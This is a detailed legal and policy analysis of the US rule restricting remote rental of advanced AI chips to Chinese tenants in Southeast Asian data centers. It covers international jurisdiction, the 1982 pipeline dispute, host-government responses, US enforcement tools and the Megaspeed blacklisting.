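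Lawyers have published little on whether ECRA authorizes the rule. Morrison Foerster's doubts are about past rentals, and Wiley's alert covers the regulations, not the statute. The Next Web wrote in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all, and that closing the gap might take a new law. BIS later published a rule based on end use, which avoids part of the problem.

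## Do other governments accept that US law follows the chip?

Governments in Southeast Asia have mostly cooperated with the US chip controls but have not conceded that US law binds companies on their territory. Malaysia has told its data centers to comply with the remote access rule. Singapore expects companies to take such rules into account but does not enforce them. China rejects the rule and has laws that could penalize companies for obeying it. European governments raised similar legal objections in 1982, when the United States tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The United States backed down within five months.

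### When may a state regulate conduct abroad?

International law treats making a rule differently from enforcing it. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case (1927). US officials therefore cannot search a data center in Johor unless Malaysia agrees. States have more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, but most governments think they need a recognized connection to that conduct. Four connections could matter for a rental:

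| Ground | What a state may regulate | A Malaysian operator with a tenant in Shanghai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | Conduct inside its borders | The servers and the operator's staff are in Malaysia |
| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies, anywhere | The operator is Malaysian and the tenant is Chinese |
| Effects | Conduct abroad with direct and substantial effects at home | Possible, but the effects depend on what the tenant does later |
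| Protection | Conduct abroad that threatens its security | The best fit, at least for military and intelligence uses |

The argument that the chips are American does not fit any of these well. The United States can set conditions on goods leaving its territory, but a server in Johor is already outside that territory and may never have been in it. People and companies have a nationality, and ships and aircraft get one through registration, but chips have none. Having some American shareholders would not make the operator American either, because the International Court of Justice, in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), linked a company's nationality to the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office.

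The connection to the US is even looser for most of Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan and fall under the EAR because of the US technology used to design or manufacture them. If that were enough for jurisdiction, a country that supplied one essential machine to a factory could regulate everything the factory made, for as long as the products lasted. Several countries could do this to the same chip, and their rules could conflict.

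The US government can reply that other countries have tolerated its reexport controls for decades. During the Cold War, its allies coordinated their own controls with it through a committee known as CoCom. Long toleration of a practice can help create a rule of international law, but only if states accept the practice as lawful. Many companies obey the EAR because they want to keep receiving shipments, so their compliance is weak evidence that their governments consider the controls lawful.

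### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s, European companies had contracts to supply turbines, compressors and other equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned US companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban hurt some European manufacturers because their turbines used rotors from General Electric.

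In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to US companies' foreign affiliates and to foreign companies that used US patents or licences (Congressional Research Service, *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack*, 1982). A French company could then break US law by shipping a French-made compressor from a French port, because the design had come from the United States. The foreign direct product rule that now covers Nvidia's chips is based on much the same idea.

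The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.* (1982) called the changes "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction which are unlawful under international law". The Communities argued that the United States was regulating what European companies did in Europe, and that goods and technology have no nationality that could give the United States jurisdiction over whoever holds them. They also thought the exports did not affect the United States directly enough to justify jurisdiction. Reagan had imposed the ban under the President's foreign policy powers, in response to events in Poland, so it was hard to justify as protecting US security.

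Some European companies had promised in their licence agreements to obey US export rules, and the new regulations relied partly on these promises. The Communities objected to this too, arguing that a government that systematically encouraged such clauses was misusing private contracts to get around the limits on its own jurisdiction.

European governments then ordered companies to ignore the ban. The United Kingdom's *Statement and Order Concerning the American Export Embargo* (1982) relied on a 1980 statute that lets ministers forbid compliance with foreign trade measures, and the trade secretary used that statute to direct four companies to carry on despite the ban. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors or face penalties. When Dresser France delivered them in August, the US Commerce Department cut it off from US goods and technology,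 and later took similar action against other European suppliers. Dresser France's American parent asked a federal court in Washington to block the sanction and lost.

### The Dutch judgment

A Dutch court considered the US ban in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). Sensor was a Dutch company whose ultimate parent was American. It had agreed to sell geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French buyer that would send them on to the Soviet Union. Sensor then refused to deliver because of the ban, and the buyer sued.

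On 17 September 1982, the president of the district court in The Hague ruled for the buyer and ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones or pay a daily penalty. Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands and was therefore Dutch, so the United States could not base jurisdiction on nationality. Nor could it rely on the protection ground, because serving US foreign policy was not enough. The judge also could not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

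The judgment offers a Malaysian operator only limited help. It came from a trial court in urgent proceedings, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. The judge also mentioned that the goods did not originate in the United States, which leaves some room to argue that US-origin goods should be treated differently. An AI chip designed in California and made in Taiwan is somewhere between the two. But the case shows that local law can require a company to perform its contract with a customer even when US law forbids it.

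### How the dispute ended

Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982. He presented this as part of an understanding with the allies to study their trade with the Soviet Union and tighten controls on it, though France denied being a party to any agreement. The Commerce Department withdrew its sanctions on the European suppliers and the pipeline went ahead, but neither side gave up its legal position. In 1985, Congress made it harder for the President to use foreign policy controls to break existing contracts, but the United States kept its reexport controls.

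The Europeans seem to have won mainly because their governments were united and willing to order companies to ship. It also helped that they could largely build the equipment themselves. Malaysia is in a weaker position. It could order an operator in Johor to keep serving its Chinese tenants, but it could not make Nvidia or a Taiwanese server maker send the operator more chips.

### Which US arguments fit a chip rental?

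The security argument is stronger now than it was in 1982. BIS justifies the remote access rule by citing direct threats to US security, whereas the pipeline sanctions were mostly punishment for events in Poland. The protection ground traditionally covers conduct such as espionage or counterfeiting a state's currency. Renting a cluster to a Chinese military laboratory is arguably close to such conduct, but renting it to a company that trains a shopping assistant is not, even if the company could in theory use the chips for something more dangerous.

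It would also be awkward for the United States if every country relied on such a broad idea of security. China could say that the US armed forces use products containing Chinese minerals, and demand a say over who receives those products. It tried something similar in October 2025, when it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The next month it suspended the measure for a year. So although China objects to the US rule, it does not really object to export law following goods abroad.

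The buyer's acceptance of US terms is a good argument against an operator that signed an end-user certificate or received its chips under a licence with conditions on tenants, since that operator had notice of the conditions. The argument does not work against someone who bought the servers second-hand and signed nothing. It is also unclear whether a promise made in 2024 to obey US export law covers a restriction from November 2026, unless the contract says so. The European objection of 1982 still applies, because a company that accepts duties to its supplier cannot give away its government's authority.

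A government can give that consent itself, so the US position is strongest in the Gulf, where the UAE negotiated chip access directly with Washington and the country's main AI company accepted monitoring. It is weakest for an independent operator in Johor that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese tenant since 2025.

The United States can also avoid most of these problems by arguing that it is free not to supply companies that rent to China. International law generally lets a country choose what it exports. BIS's threat of "future export restrictions" for operators that carry on without a licence fits this argument well, but less so when an operator's next server comes from Taiwan, because the United States then has to tell a Taiwanese manufacturer whom to supply.

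### Malaysia

Malaysia has traditionally said it recognizes only United Nations sanctions, and it repeated this in May 2024, when US Treasury officials visited to discuss Iranian oil. But it has been much more accommodating on AI chips.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that it would require a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Section 12 requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that an item will be misused. The ministry said this would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says the controls followed pressure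 from Washington.

A dealer in Johor that wants to send Nvidia servers to Shenzhen therefore needs permission from both Malaysia and the United States. Malaysian customs officers can stop the shipment under their own law, without deciding whether the EAR apply in Malaysia. But the permit rule covers only movement, so it does not apply when the servers stay in Johor and a company in Shenzhen uses them over the internet. The phrase "US origin" is also odd, because most of these chips count as foreign-made under the EAR. Malaysia presumably meant to include them, since the rule would have little effect otherwise.

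Malaysia may have promised more in a trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025, which commits it to align with US export controls. The agreement's status has been uncertain since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2026 against the emergency tariffs that formed much of its background.

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. According to AsiaOne, anyone applying to build one would have to disclose who would operate it, where it would be and how many graphics processors it would bring in. Malaysia apparently does not collect this information systematically now. The proposal as described does not require operators to identify their tenants, although the ministry could add that requirement.

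Johari also said that day that the government had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Johari could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the processors for its own data centers, and the permit rule does have that gap. But by the following week, Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried.

After BIS announced the remote access rule, Johari said that data center operators should comply with it and that it would give investors "clear direction". Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew the requirements. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari also wanted Washington to explain licensing and the provision of data center services to third parties, which is the part of the rule that affects rentals.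 Johari was more guarded about past conduct, saying "We cannot simply accuse" and that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had traded or reexported chips in breach of US rules.

A week later, Malaysia went further and passed on a US blacklist through one of its own agencies. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment authority tell operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide services to them, Mustaffa reports. It is unclear whether the notice has legal force, but the authority also handles investment approvals, so most operators are unlikely to ignore it.

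This doesn't show that Malaysia accepts US jurisdiction in principle. A minister's statement that companies should comply is not a statute, and Malaysia could support the rule for commercial reasons while thinking it goes too far. Those reasons are strong, because the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore.

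The stock market's reaction also showed how much Malaysia had at stake. Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (2026) reported that on 17 November, shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia on AI data centers, fell nearly 10%, and those of its parent fell 8%. The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026) reported that five companies' shares fell far enough to trigger a suspension of intraday short selling. The Star called the fall a knee-jerk reaction, and one day's prices are a poor guide to how many rentals the rule will end. A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had not left Johor, but that projects without a clear way to comply could struggle to get funding.

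### Singapore

A minister told Singapore's parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, 2025). Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows controls that groups of countries have agreed on. The government still expected companies to take unilateral controls into account where they applied to their international business, and said it would not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade those controls.

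*Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) repeats this policy and says that Singapore will investigate only breaches of its own laws. An operator in Singapore that rents a cluster to ByteDance without a US licence would therefore not commit an offence there merely by breaching the EAR.

A company could commit an offence under local law by lying to its supplier. In late February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to restricted Nvidia chips, according to WorldECR (2025). Prosecutors alleged that the men had deceived server suppliers about who would ultimately receive the machines, some of which Singapore-based companies had sent on to Malaysia. The charges concerned the false statements to suppliers, so prosecutors did not have to prove a breach of US law.

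This gives the US rules some indirect force in Singapore. Because BIS requires suppliers to investigate their customers, suppliers ask operators who the chips' users will be, and an operator that lies to get the chips may be committing fraud. Prosecutors could bring a similar case over a rental, for example if an operator tells a server maker that its tenants are all Singaporean banks when it has already signed a lease with a company in Shanghai. It would be much harder to prosecute an operator that answered honestly or whose supplier never asked.

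Singapore has also disputed that vast numbers of chips pass through it. Nvidia booked 22% of its sales to entities in Singapore, but only about 1% physically arrived there, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Companies often pay through a regional headquarters and have the goods delivered elsewhere. Sales figures are therefore weak evidence of smuggling into Singapore, but this explanation doesn't show where the other chips went or who is using them.

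In Singapore's first response to the remote access rule, two ministries said they were studying it and talking to affected companies and US officials, including about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They did not challenge the US government's right to make the rule. By 18 November, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Singapore may hope for a list of approved companies like the one the UAE received in July.

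However, Singapore has complained about how the United States handles enforcement. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests. Singapore began looking into Megaspeed in February 2025 and realized only in June that BIS was also interested, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). The United States may have had reasons to keep its evidence secret, but Singapore can prosecute a false statement only if it can check the statement against what happened, and the records are often in another country.

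### Thailand, Indonesia and the Gulf

Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" of US goods to China, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. The minister promised to scrutinize companies more closely, especially data centers. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. States usually investigate abroad through such requests, which depend on the host's consent.

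Gulf operators have needed US licences since 2023. The remote access rule restored that requirement for the country groups that include the Gulf states, so their governments lost less than Malaysia or Singapore did. The new limit on large Chinese tenants does affect them, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia have reason to accept it quietly because G42 and Humain still depend on US approvals. Both governments have in practice accepted US conditions on chips inside their territory, but as part of a bargain. That gives them no reason to agree that the United States could have imposed the same conditions without asking.

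### China's laws against foreign restrictions

China objected the day after BIS announced the rule. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

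In January 2021, China's commerce ministry issued rules to counter the "unjustified extra-territorial application" of foreign laws. They cover foreign measures that wrongly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in a third country. A US rule that stops a company in Shanghai from renting chips from a company in Malaysia fits that description almost exactly.

Under the Chinese rules, a Chinese company affected by a foreign measure reports it to the commerce ministry within 30 days. The ministry then assesses whether the measure is unjustified, and it can issue an order that forbids compliance and grant exemptions. If someone obeys the foreign measure anyway and harms a Chinese company, that company can sue for compensation in a Chinese court. The Chinese rules do not forbid an operator to comply with the remote access rule until the ministry issues an order against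 it.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China adopted in June 2021, does not depend on such an order. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to implement, or help implement, foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organizations, and lets those harmed sue. Regulations from March 2025 added detail on the penalties the government can impose, including limits on trade and investment. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the Chinese commerce ministry said that anyone who carried out or helped with the US measures could be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

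### An operator caught between the two

Suppose an operator in Johor has rented 1,000 B200s to a company in Shanghai until 2030. The chips' total computing power is 36 million TPP, three times the US threshold. If the operator keeps renting them out without a licence after 17 February 2027, it risks losing access to US chips. If it ends the contract to comply with US law, the tenant could sue it in China.

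The Chinese lawsuit matters more to operators with ties to China. A Malaysian company with no money, staff or customers there could probably ignore it, because Malaysian courts might refuse to enforce the judgment. A company that buys its cooling equipment from China or borrows from a Chinese bank has more to lose, as does a large American cloud company with a business in China.

The more immediate danger is an ordinary breach of contract claim. The parties may well have chosen Singaporean or English law, and under both, a party can often be excused if performance becomes illegal in the place where it has to perform. That place is Malaysia, and no Malaysian law seems to forbid the rental. Like Sensor, the operator could then face a US prohibition that its own courts do not treat as an excuse.

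A well-drafted contract would avoid this by letting the operator stop if US export law requires it, but the operator may still have to prove that it does. In *Kuvera Resources v. JPMorgan Chase* (2023), Singapore's Court of Appeal did not let a bank rely on a clause about US sanctions, because the bank had not shown that the payment would breach them. An operator with a new tenant above the threshold could probably meet this test, but one whose rental has not changed since 2025 would have a harder time, because it is doubtful that US law forbids such a rental.

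The operator could reduce the risk by cutting the tenant to 333 chips, just below the threshold, though the tenant would still want compensation for the rest. It could also apply for a US licence and ask the tenant to wait, but the application would probably require information that the tenant does not want the US government to have. A binding Malaysian order to obey the US rule would help the operator most, because the rental would then be illegal in Malaysia, where the operator performs it. Some operators may therefore want Malaysia to legislate, even if they dislike the US rule.

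Chinese tenants also have reasons not to sue. ByteDance and Alibaba need computing power abroad, and a company that has sued cloud operators would find it harder to rent more. China may prefer to retaliate directly against the United States rather than Malaysian operators, especially since it wants good relations with Southeast Asia.

### The threat to countries that "tolerate evasion"

The United States has also put pressure on the host governments. In the remote access rule, BIS says that the Commerce Department will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider these consequences:

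- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

BIS does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that knowingly let smugglers send servers to China would presumably qualify. Singapore is a harder case because it investigates fraud but openly declines to enforce US export controls. If an operator there rented a large cluster to a Chinese company without a US licence but deceived no one, Singapore might have no law to use against the operator. The United States could call that tolerance, but Singapore could answer that no country has a general duty to enforce another's export laws, and that US agencies had not shared the evidence it asked for.

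Tighter licensing is the most credible of these threats against a country. The Commerce Department can impose it by changing its own regulations, and it has just done so to five countries. A host state has little basis in international law to complain if the United States sells it fewer chips. Import restrictions would be harder to justify because they could breach US trade commitments, although the United States claims broad freedom to decide when security exceptions apply. After the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision, the President would also need a different statute for new tariffs, such as section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which requires a Commerce Department investigation into whether the imports themselves threaten national security.

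The threat may work even if Washington never carries it out. Malaysia and Singapore both want more chips over the next few years, and each would suffer if Washington gave the other better terms. But if Washington threatens too much, it could encourage operators to buy Chinese chips, where they can get them, or give host governments a reason to resist together, as the Europeans did in 1982.

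## What can the United States do to an operator that does not comply?

The United States can punish a foreign operator mainly by cutting off its supply of new chips, parts and software. It has far less power over the servers the operator already has. Even if the remote access rule is valid, US officers cannot inspect or seize servers in Johor without Malaysia's consent.

The threat is therefore serious for an operator that wants to grow, but less so if it already has all the chips it needs. BIS also has to find out who the tenants are before it can act. It does not appear to have penalized anyone under the rule. In November 2026 it blacklisted seven companies connected with Megaspeed, but its stated reason was the risk that they would divert hardware, not that they rented it out.

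### Fines and criminal charges

Under ECRA, BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Anyone who breaks the rules wilfully can face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison.

Suppose an operator in Johor starts renting 1,000 B200s to a company in Shanghai without the licence it needs. If the chips are worth $40,000 each, the transaction is arguably worth $40 million, and the maximum civil penalty is twice that, or $80 million. The penalty formula fits sales better than rentals, so BIS might instead use the rent as the transaction's value.

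Collecting a penalty would be hard. Courts generally do not enforce penalties owed to a foreign government, so a company with no assets in the United States could probably refuse to pay. It would be more likely to pay if payment were a condition of getting chips again.

Criminal charges can affect an operator's managers even when the United States cannot reach the company itself, because the managers risk arrest whenever they travel. Malaysia and Singapore have extradition treaties with the United States, but extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Renting chips to a Chinese company without a US licence does not seem to be a crime in Malaysia or Singapore, though lying to a supplier or a bank often is.

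Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, in 2018 at the request of the United States. The case arose from US sanctions on Iran that Canada did not share, but a Canadian judge let the extradition case continue because her alleged lie to a bank could be fraud in Canada. An operator's manager who signed a false certificate about tenants would face a similar risk of extradition, while one who openly ignored the US rule might be safer.

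The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports seventeen defendants charged in six chip investigations under the Trump administration and claims an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties over the Biden administration. It gives no amounts, and a few large settlements could account for much of that increase. The charges concern alleged hardware smuggling, so they are weak evidence of how prosecutors would handle a rental.

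### Denial orders

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in items subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from supplying it with those items. A full order normally follows a proven violation or a settlement. A temporary denial order is much faster, because BIS can issue one without hearing the company first if it considers this necessary to prevent an imminent violation. A temporary order usually lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

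A denial order can hurt a company much more than a fine, as the case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows. In 2017, ZTE agreed to pay about $890 million over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea, and it stayed in business. In April 2018, the Commerce Department activated a denial order because ZTE had made false statements about disciplining the staff involved. Within a month, ZTE said its main operations had stopped. It paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board to have the order lifted.

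But ZTE made phones and network equipment, so it needed American components every day, while a data center needs new hardware much less often. Russian airlines may be a closer comparison. In 2022, BIS issued temporary denial orders against several of them for flying American aircraft without licences, yet they kept flying many of the same aircraft inside Russia for years. However, they had the Russian government's support, and an operator in Johor could not count on similar help from Malaysia.

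Denial orders may also leave a gap for repairs. BIS's standard wording restricts servicing when the item, or something used to service it, was exported from the United States, but a server built in Taiwan may never have been in the United States. The order would still bar a supplier from sending the operator a replacement chip, but BIS might need broader wording to stop a local technician from repairing a server's fan.

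### The Entity List

BIS can add a company to the Entity List without showing that the company broke any rule. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. It needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

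The Entity List is well suited to rentals that have not changed since 2025, where BIS may have no violation to punish. BIS's threat of "future export restrictions" against operators that miss the 90-day deadline may have included adding them to the list.

Once a company is on the list, suppliers need a licence to send it any item its entry covers. Entries often cover everything subject to the EAR, which can include ordinary spare parts that would otherwise need no licence. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang 2026), BIS also treats any transaction with a listed company as a "red flag". Many suppliers and banks will therefore avoid the company even when the law allows them to deal with it.

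Listing does not require a company to switch off its servers, though, or forbid a Malaysian utility to sell it electricity. Listing also does not automatically cover the company's affiliates at present. A September 2025 rule applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later suspended it until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS generally has to list each affiliate by name.

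### General Prohibition Ten

General Prohibition Ten, which bans knowingly dealing in items involved in a violation, targets the people and companies that deal with the operator. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that BIS applies the prohibition inside and outside the United States.

An operator in Johor that transferred 1,000 B200s without a license could struggle to repair, insure, borrow against or sell the equipment. It could disclose the violation and ask BIS for permission to keep using the chips, but BIS could refuse or attach conditions.

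Unlike the Entity List, General Prohibition Ten requires a violation, so it may not apply to an unchanged rental. It also requires knowledge of the violation, and a Malaysian supermarket that rents a few of the same chips would not normally know how the operator had treated its other customers.

BIS applied the prohibition very broadly in May 2025, when it took the position that Huawei had designed or made its Ascend AI chips in violation of the EAR. On that view, anyone in the world who knowingly uses one may be breaking US law. Huawei has continued to sell the chips in China, so the warning probably works best on companies that want to keep buying from American suppliers.

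### When does losing access to chips matter most?

A growing operator has the most to lose if BIS cuts off its supply of US chips. An operator that had borrowed money for a 50-megawatt building but filled only a tenth of it would still have to pay for the building and any electricity it had reserved, while the other 45 megawatts earned nothing from US chips. An $80 million fine would be paid once, but the lost business could continue for years. Lenders might also demand early repayment, because loan agreements often treat a breach of export controls as a default.

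An operator with 1,000 chips, one tenant and no plans to expand is harder to threaten. Some of its chips will fail, but probably slowly. Meta reported that faults in processors and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have been losing chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The actual rate would be lower because many such faults do not require a new chip. The operator might struggle to provide everything it had promised for five years, but its tenant could keep using most of the cluster for a long time.

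Such an operator also has less reason to care about its reputation with the US government if its owners formed the company for a single lease. It might still worry about travel restrictions on its managers, the loss of software support, or a local landlord who wants no trouble with the United States.

The United States therefore has the most leverage before the chips arrive. A supplier can halt a delivery within a day, but acting against a server that is already running may take a government months of work and require another country's help.

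### The November 2026 blacklisting

On 23 November 2026, four days after the remote access rule took effect, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List:

| Company | Country in the listing | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Operator |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that dealt with Megaspeed |
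| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary, apparently Indonesian |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven entities were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say a diversion had taken place, or identify any chips or sites. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse licence applications.

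*US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and promised to pursue every legal avenue. Apex may be the first Alibaba subsidiary the United States has listed. Alibaba itself is not on the list, and even the suspended affiliates rule would not have extended the restrictions from a subsidiary to its parent.

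The listing probably changes less for Apex than for Megaspeed. As a subsidiary of a Chinese company, Apex already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, and operators already needed one to rent Apex a large cluster. If a tenant is not the end user of a rented chip, an operator might still be able to rent Apex a small number of chips without breaking US law, though few operators would want to.

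Speedmatrix is the clearest connection to Malaysia. *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times report in which five people said Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor built by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Two people also said smugglers sometimes took chips meant for such data centers into China. If the first account is right, Alibaba used the chips remotely, which was not clearly illegal at the time, but smuggling them to China would have been. BIS did not list YTL.

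According to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), Malaysia's trade ministry also corrected the US list when it announced its notice telling data centers to avoid the seven companies. Malaysian records show that PT Megaspeed International is neither a Malaysian company nor a tenant of any data center in the country. BIS may therefore have listed one of the companies under the wrong country after an investigation of about two years.

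The Malaysian notice could affect Speedmatrix faster than the US listing. BIS can stop it from getting new servers, but a landlord can refuse to house the servers it already has. Speedmatrix might then have to find another building or sell the servers, and selling its advanced chips to another Malaysian company would generally require a US licence. If Malaysia treated other operators the same way, the United States would have much more power over installed chips than its own law gives it.

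### The Megaspeed investigation so far

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive. Two US departments later confirmed this but did not reveal what the check had found.

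The Justice Department then took over as lead agency in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own work at the Justice Department's request, according to unnamed sources summarized in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). This could partly explain why BIS did not list Megaspeed until 17 months after the check, since prosecutors sometimes prefer to gather evidence before the target faces sanctions.

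Some members of Congress suspect a less innocent explanation. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) reports that two House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for documents on Nvidia's contacts with investigators. An unnamed official had said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS staff about the case in August 2025. The staff declined a meeting, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee about Nvidia and chip exports to China.

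At the start of December, news organizations reported that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia. Prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), and the Attorney General said it was not a target. Prosecutors reportedly want information about Megaspeed and the possible diversion of servers made by Super Micro, which says Megaspeed was never its customer.

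No charges against Megaspeed had become public by early December 2026. The company denies wrongdoing and says a US law firm will count its chips and check its compliance. A full count would be useful evidence about smuggling, because every missing chip would need an explanation, but it would not show who had used the remaining chips.

Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Free Malaysia Today, that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. This adds to the suspicion, but the link to Huang does not by itself show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

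### Finding the tenant

A supplier can learn a lot about an operator before delivering a server by looking up the company's owners, visiting the building, and asking for a written statement about the tenants. After delivery, it usually knows much less. Software that reports a chip's location could help detect smuggling, but it would not show whether a Malaysian bank or a company in Shanghai is using the chip.

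The operator knows more, because it signs the contract, receives the payments and sees how much computing power each customer uses. It may still not know who ultimately owns the customer, and it often cannot see what the customer is computing. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told suppliers to treat a customer's refusal to identify its ultimate parent as a warning sign. Several other signs on the list concern the customer's history and address:

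- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or bought many more afterwards.
- It has little or no presence online, or its English and foreign-language websites disagree in suspicious ways.
- Its supposed location is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- Its address is the same as, or similar to, that of a company on a US blacklist.

BIS also recommended checking when the customer was incorporated, and either visiting the data center or using an independent auditor.

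Megaspeed would have matched some of these signs. It took its present name and entered the business in 2023, after the first chip controls. Its registered office in Singapore showed no activity when The Straits Times visited in October 2025. The newspaper found an interior design company at the registered address of Megaspeed's parent in November 2026. Yet Nvidia had approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation.

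The list might not have stopped Megaspeed. BIS published it two years after Megaspeed entered the market, and some of the signs fit many honest companies. For example, many new cloud companies bought no advanced chips before October 2022 because most of the AI boom came later. A supplier that refused them all would lose much of its market, but if it accepted a plausible explanation from each, it could fail to catch another company like Megaspeed.

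Shell companies can hide who is behind a tenant. A Singaporean tenant may belong to a company in a place where the public cannot look up its owners, and the operator has no power to demand their names. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the same problem with the Entity List. When it introduced the affiliates rule, BIS said that listed companies could create new foreign companies to deceive suppliers. In an example from outside the chip trade, BIS listed a Pakistani defense organization in 2014 and ten years later was still adding companies it accused of buying American goods for that organization (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

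A tenant can also divide its work among several operators, so that each sees only its own share and there may be nobody outside the tenant who knows the total. This can be lawful, so BIS cannot assume that every divided workload is an evasion. Even detailed records might not show whether one is. Megaspeed's internal approvals, for example, do not name the final users.

### Does BIS have enough people?

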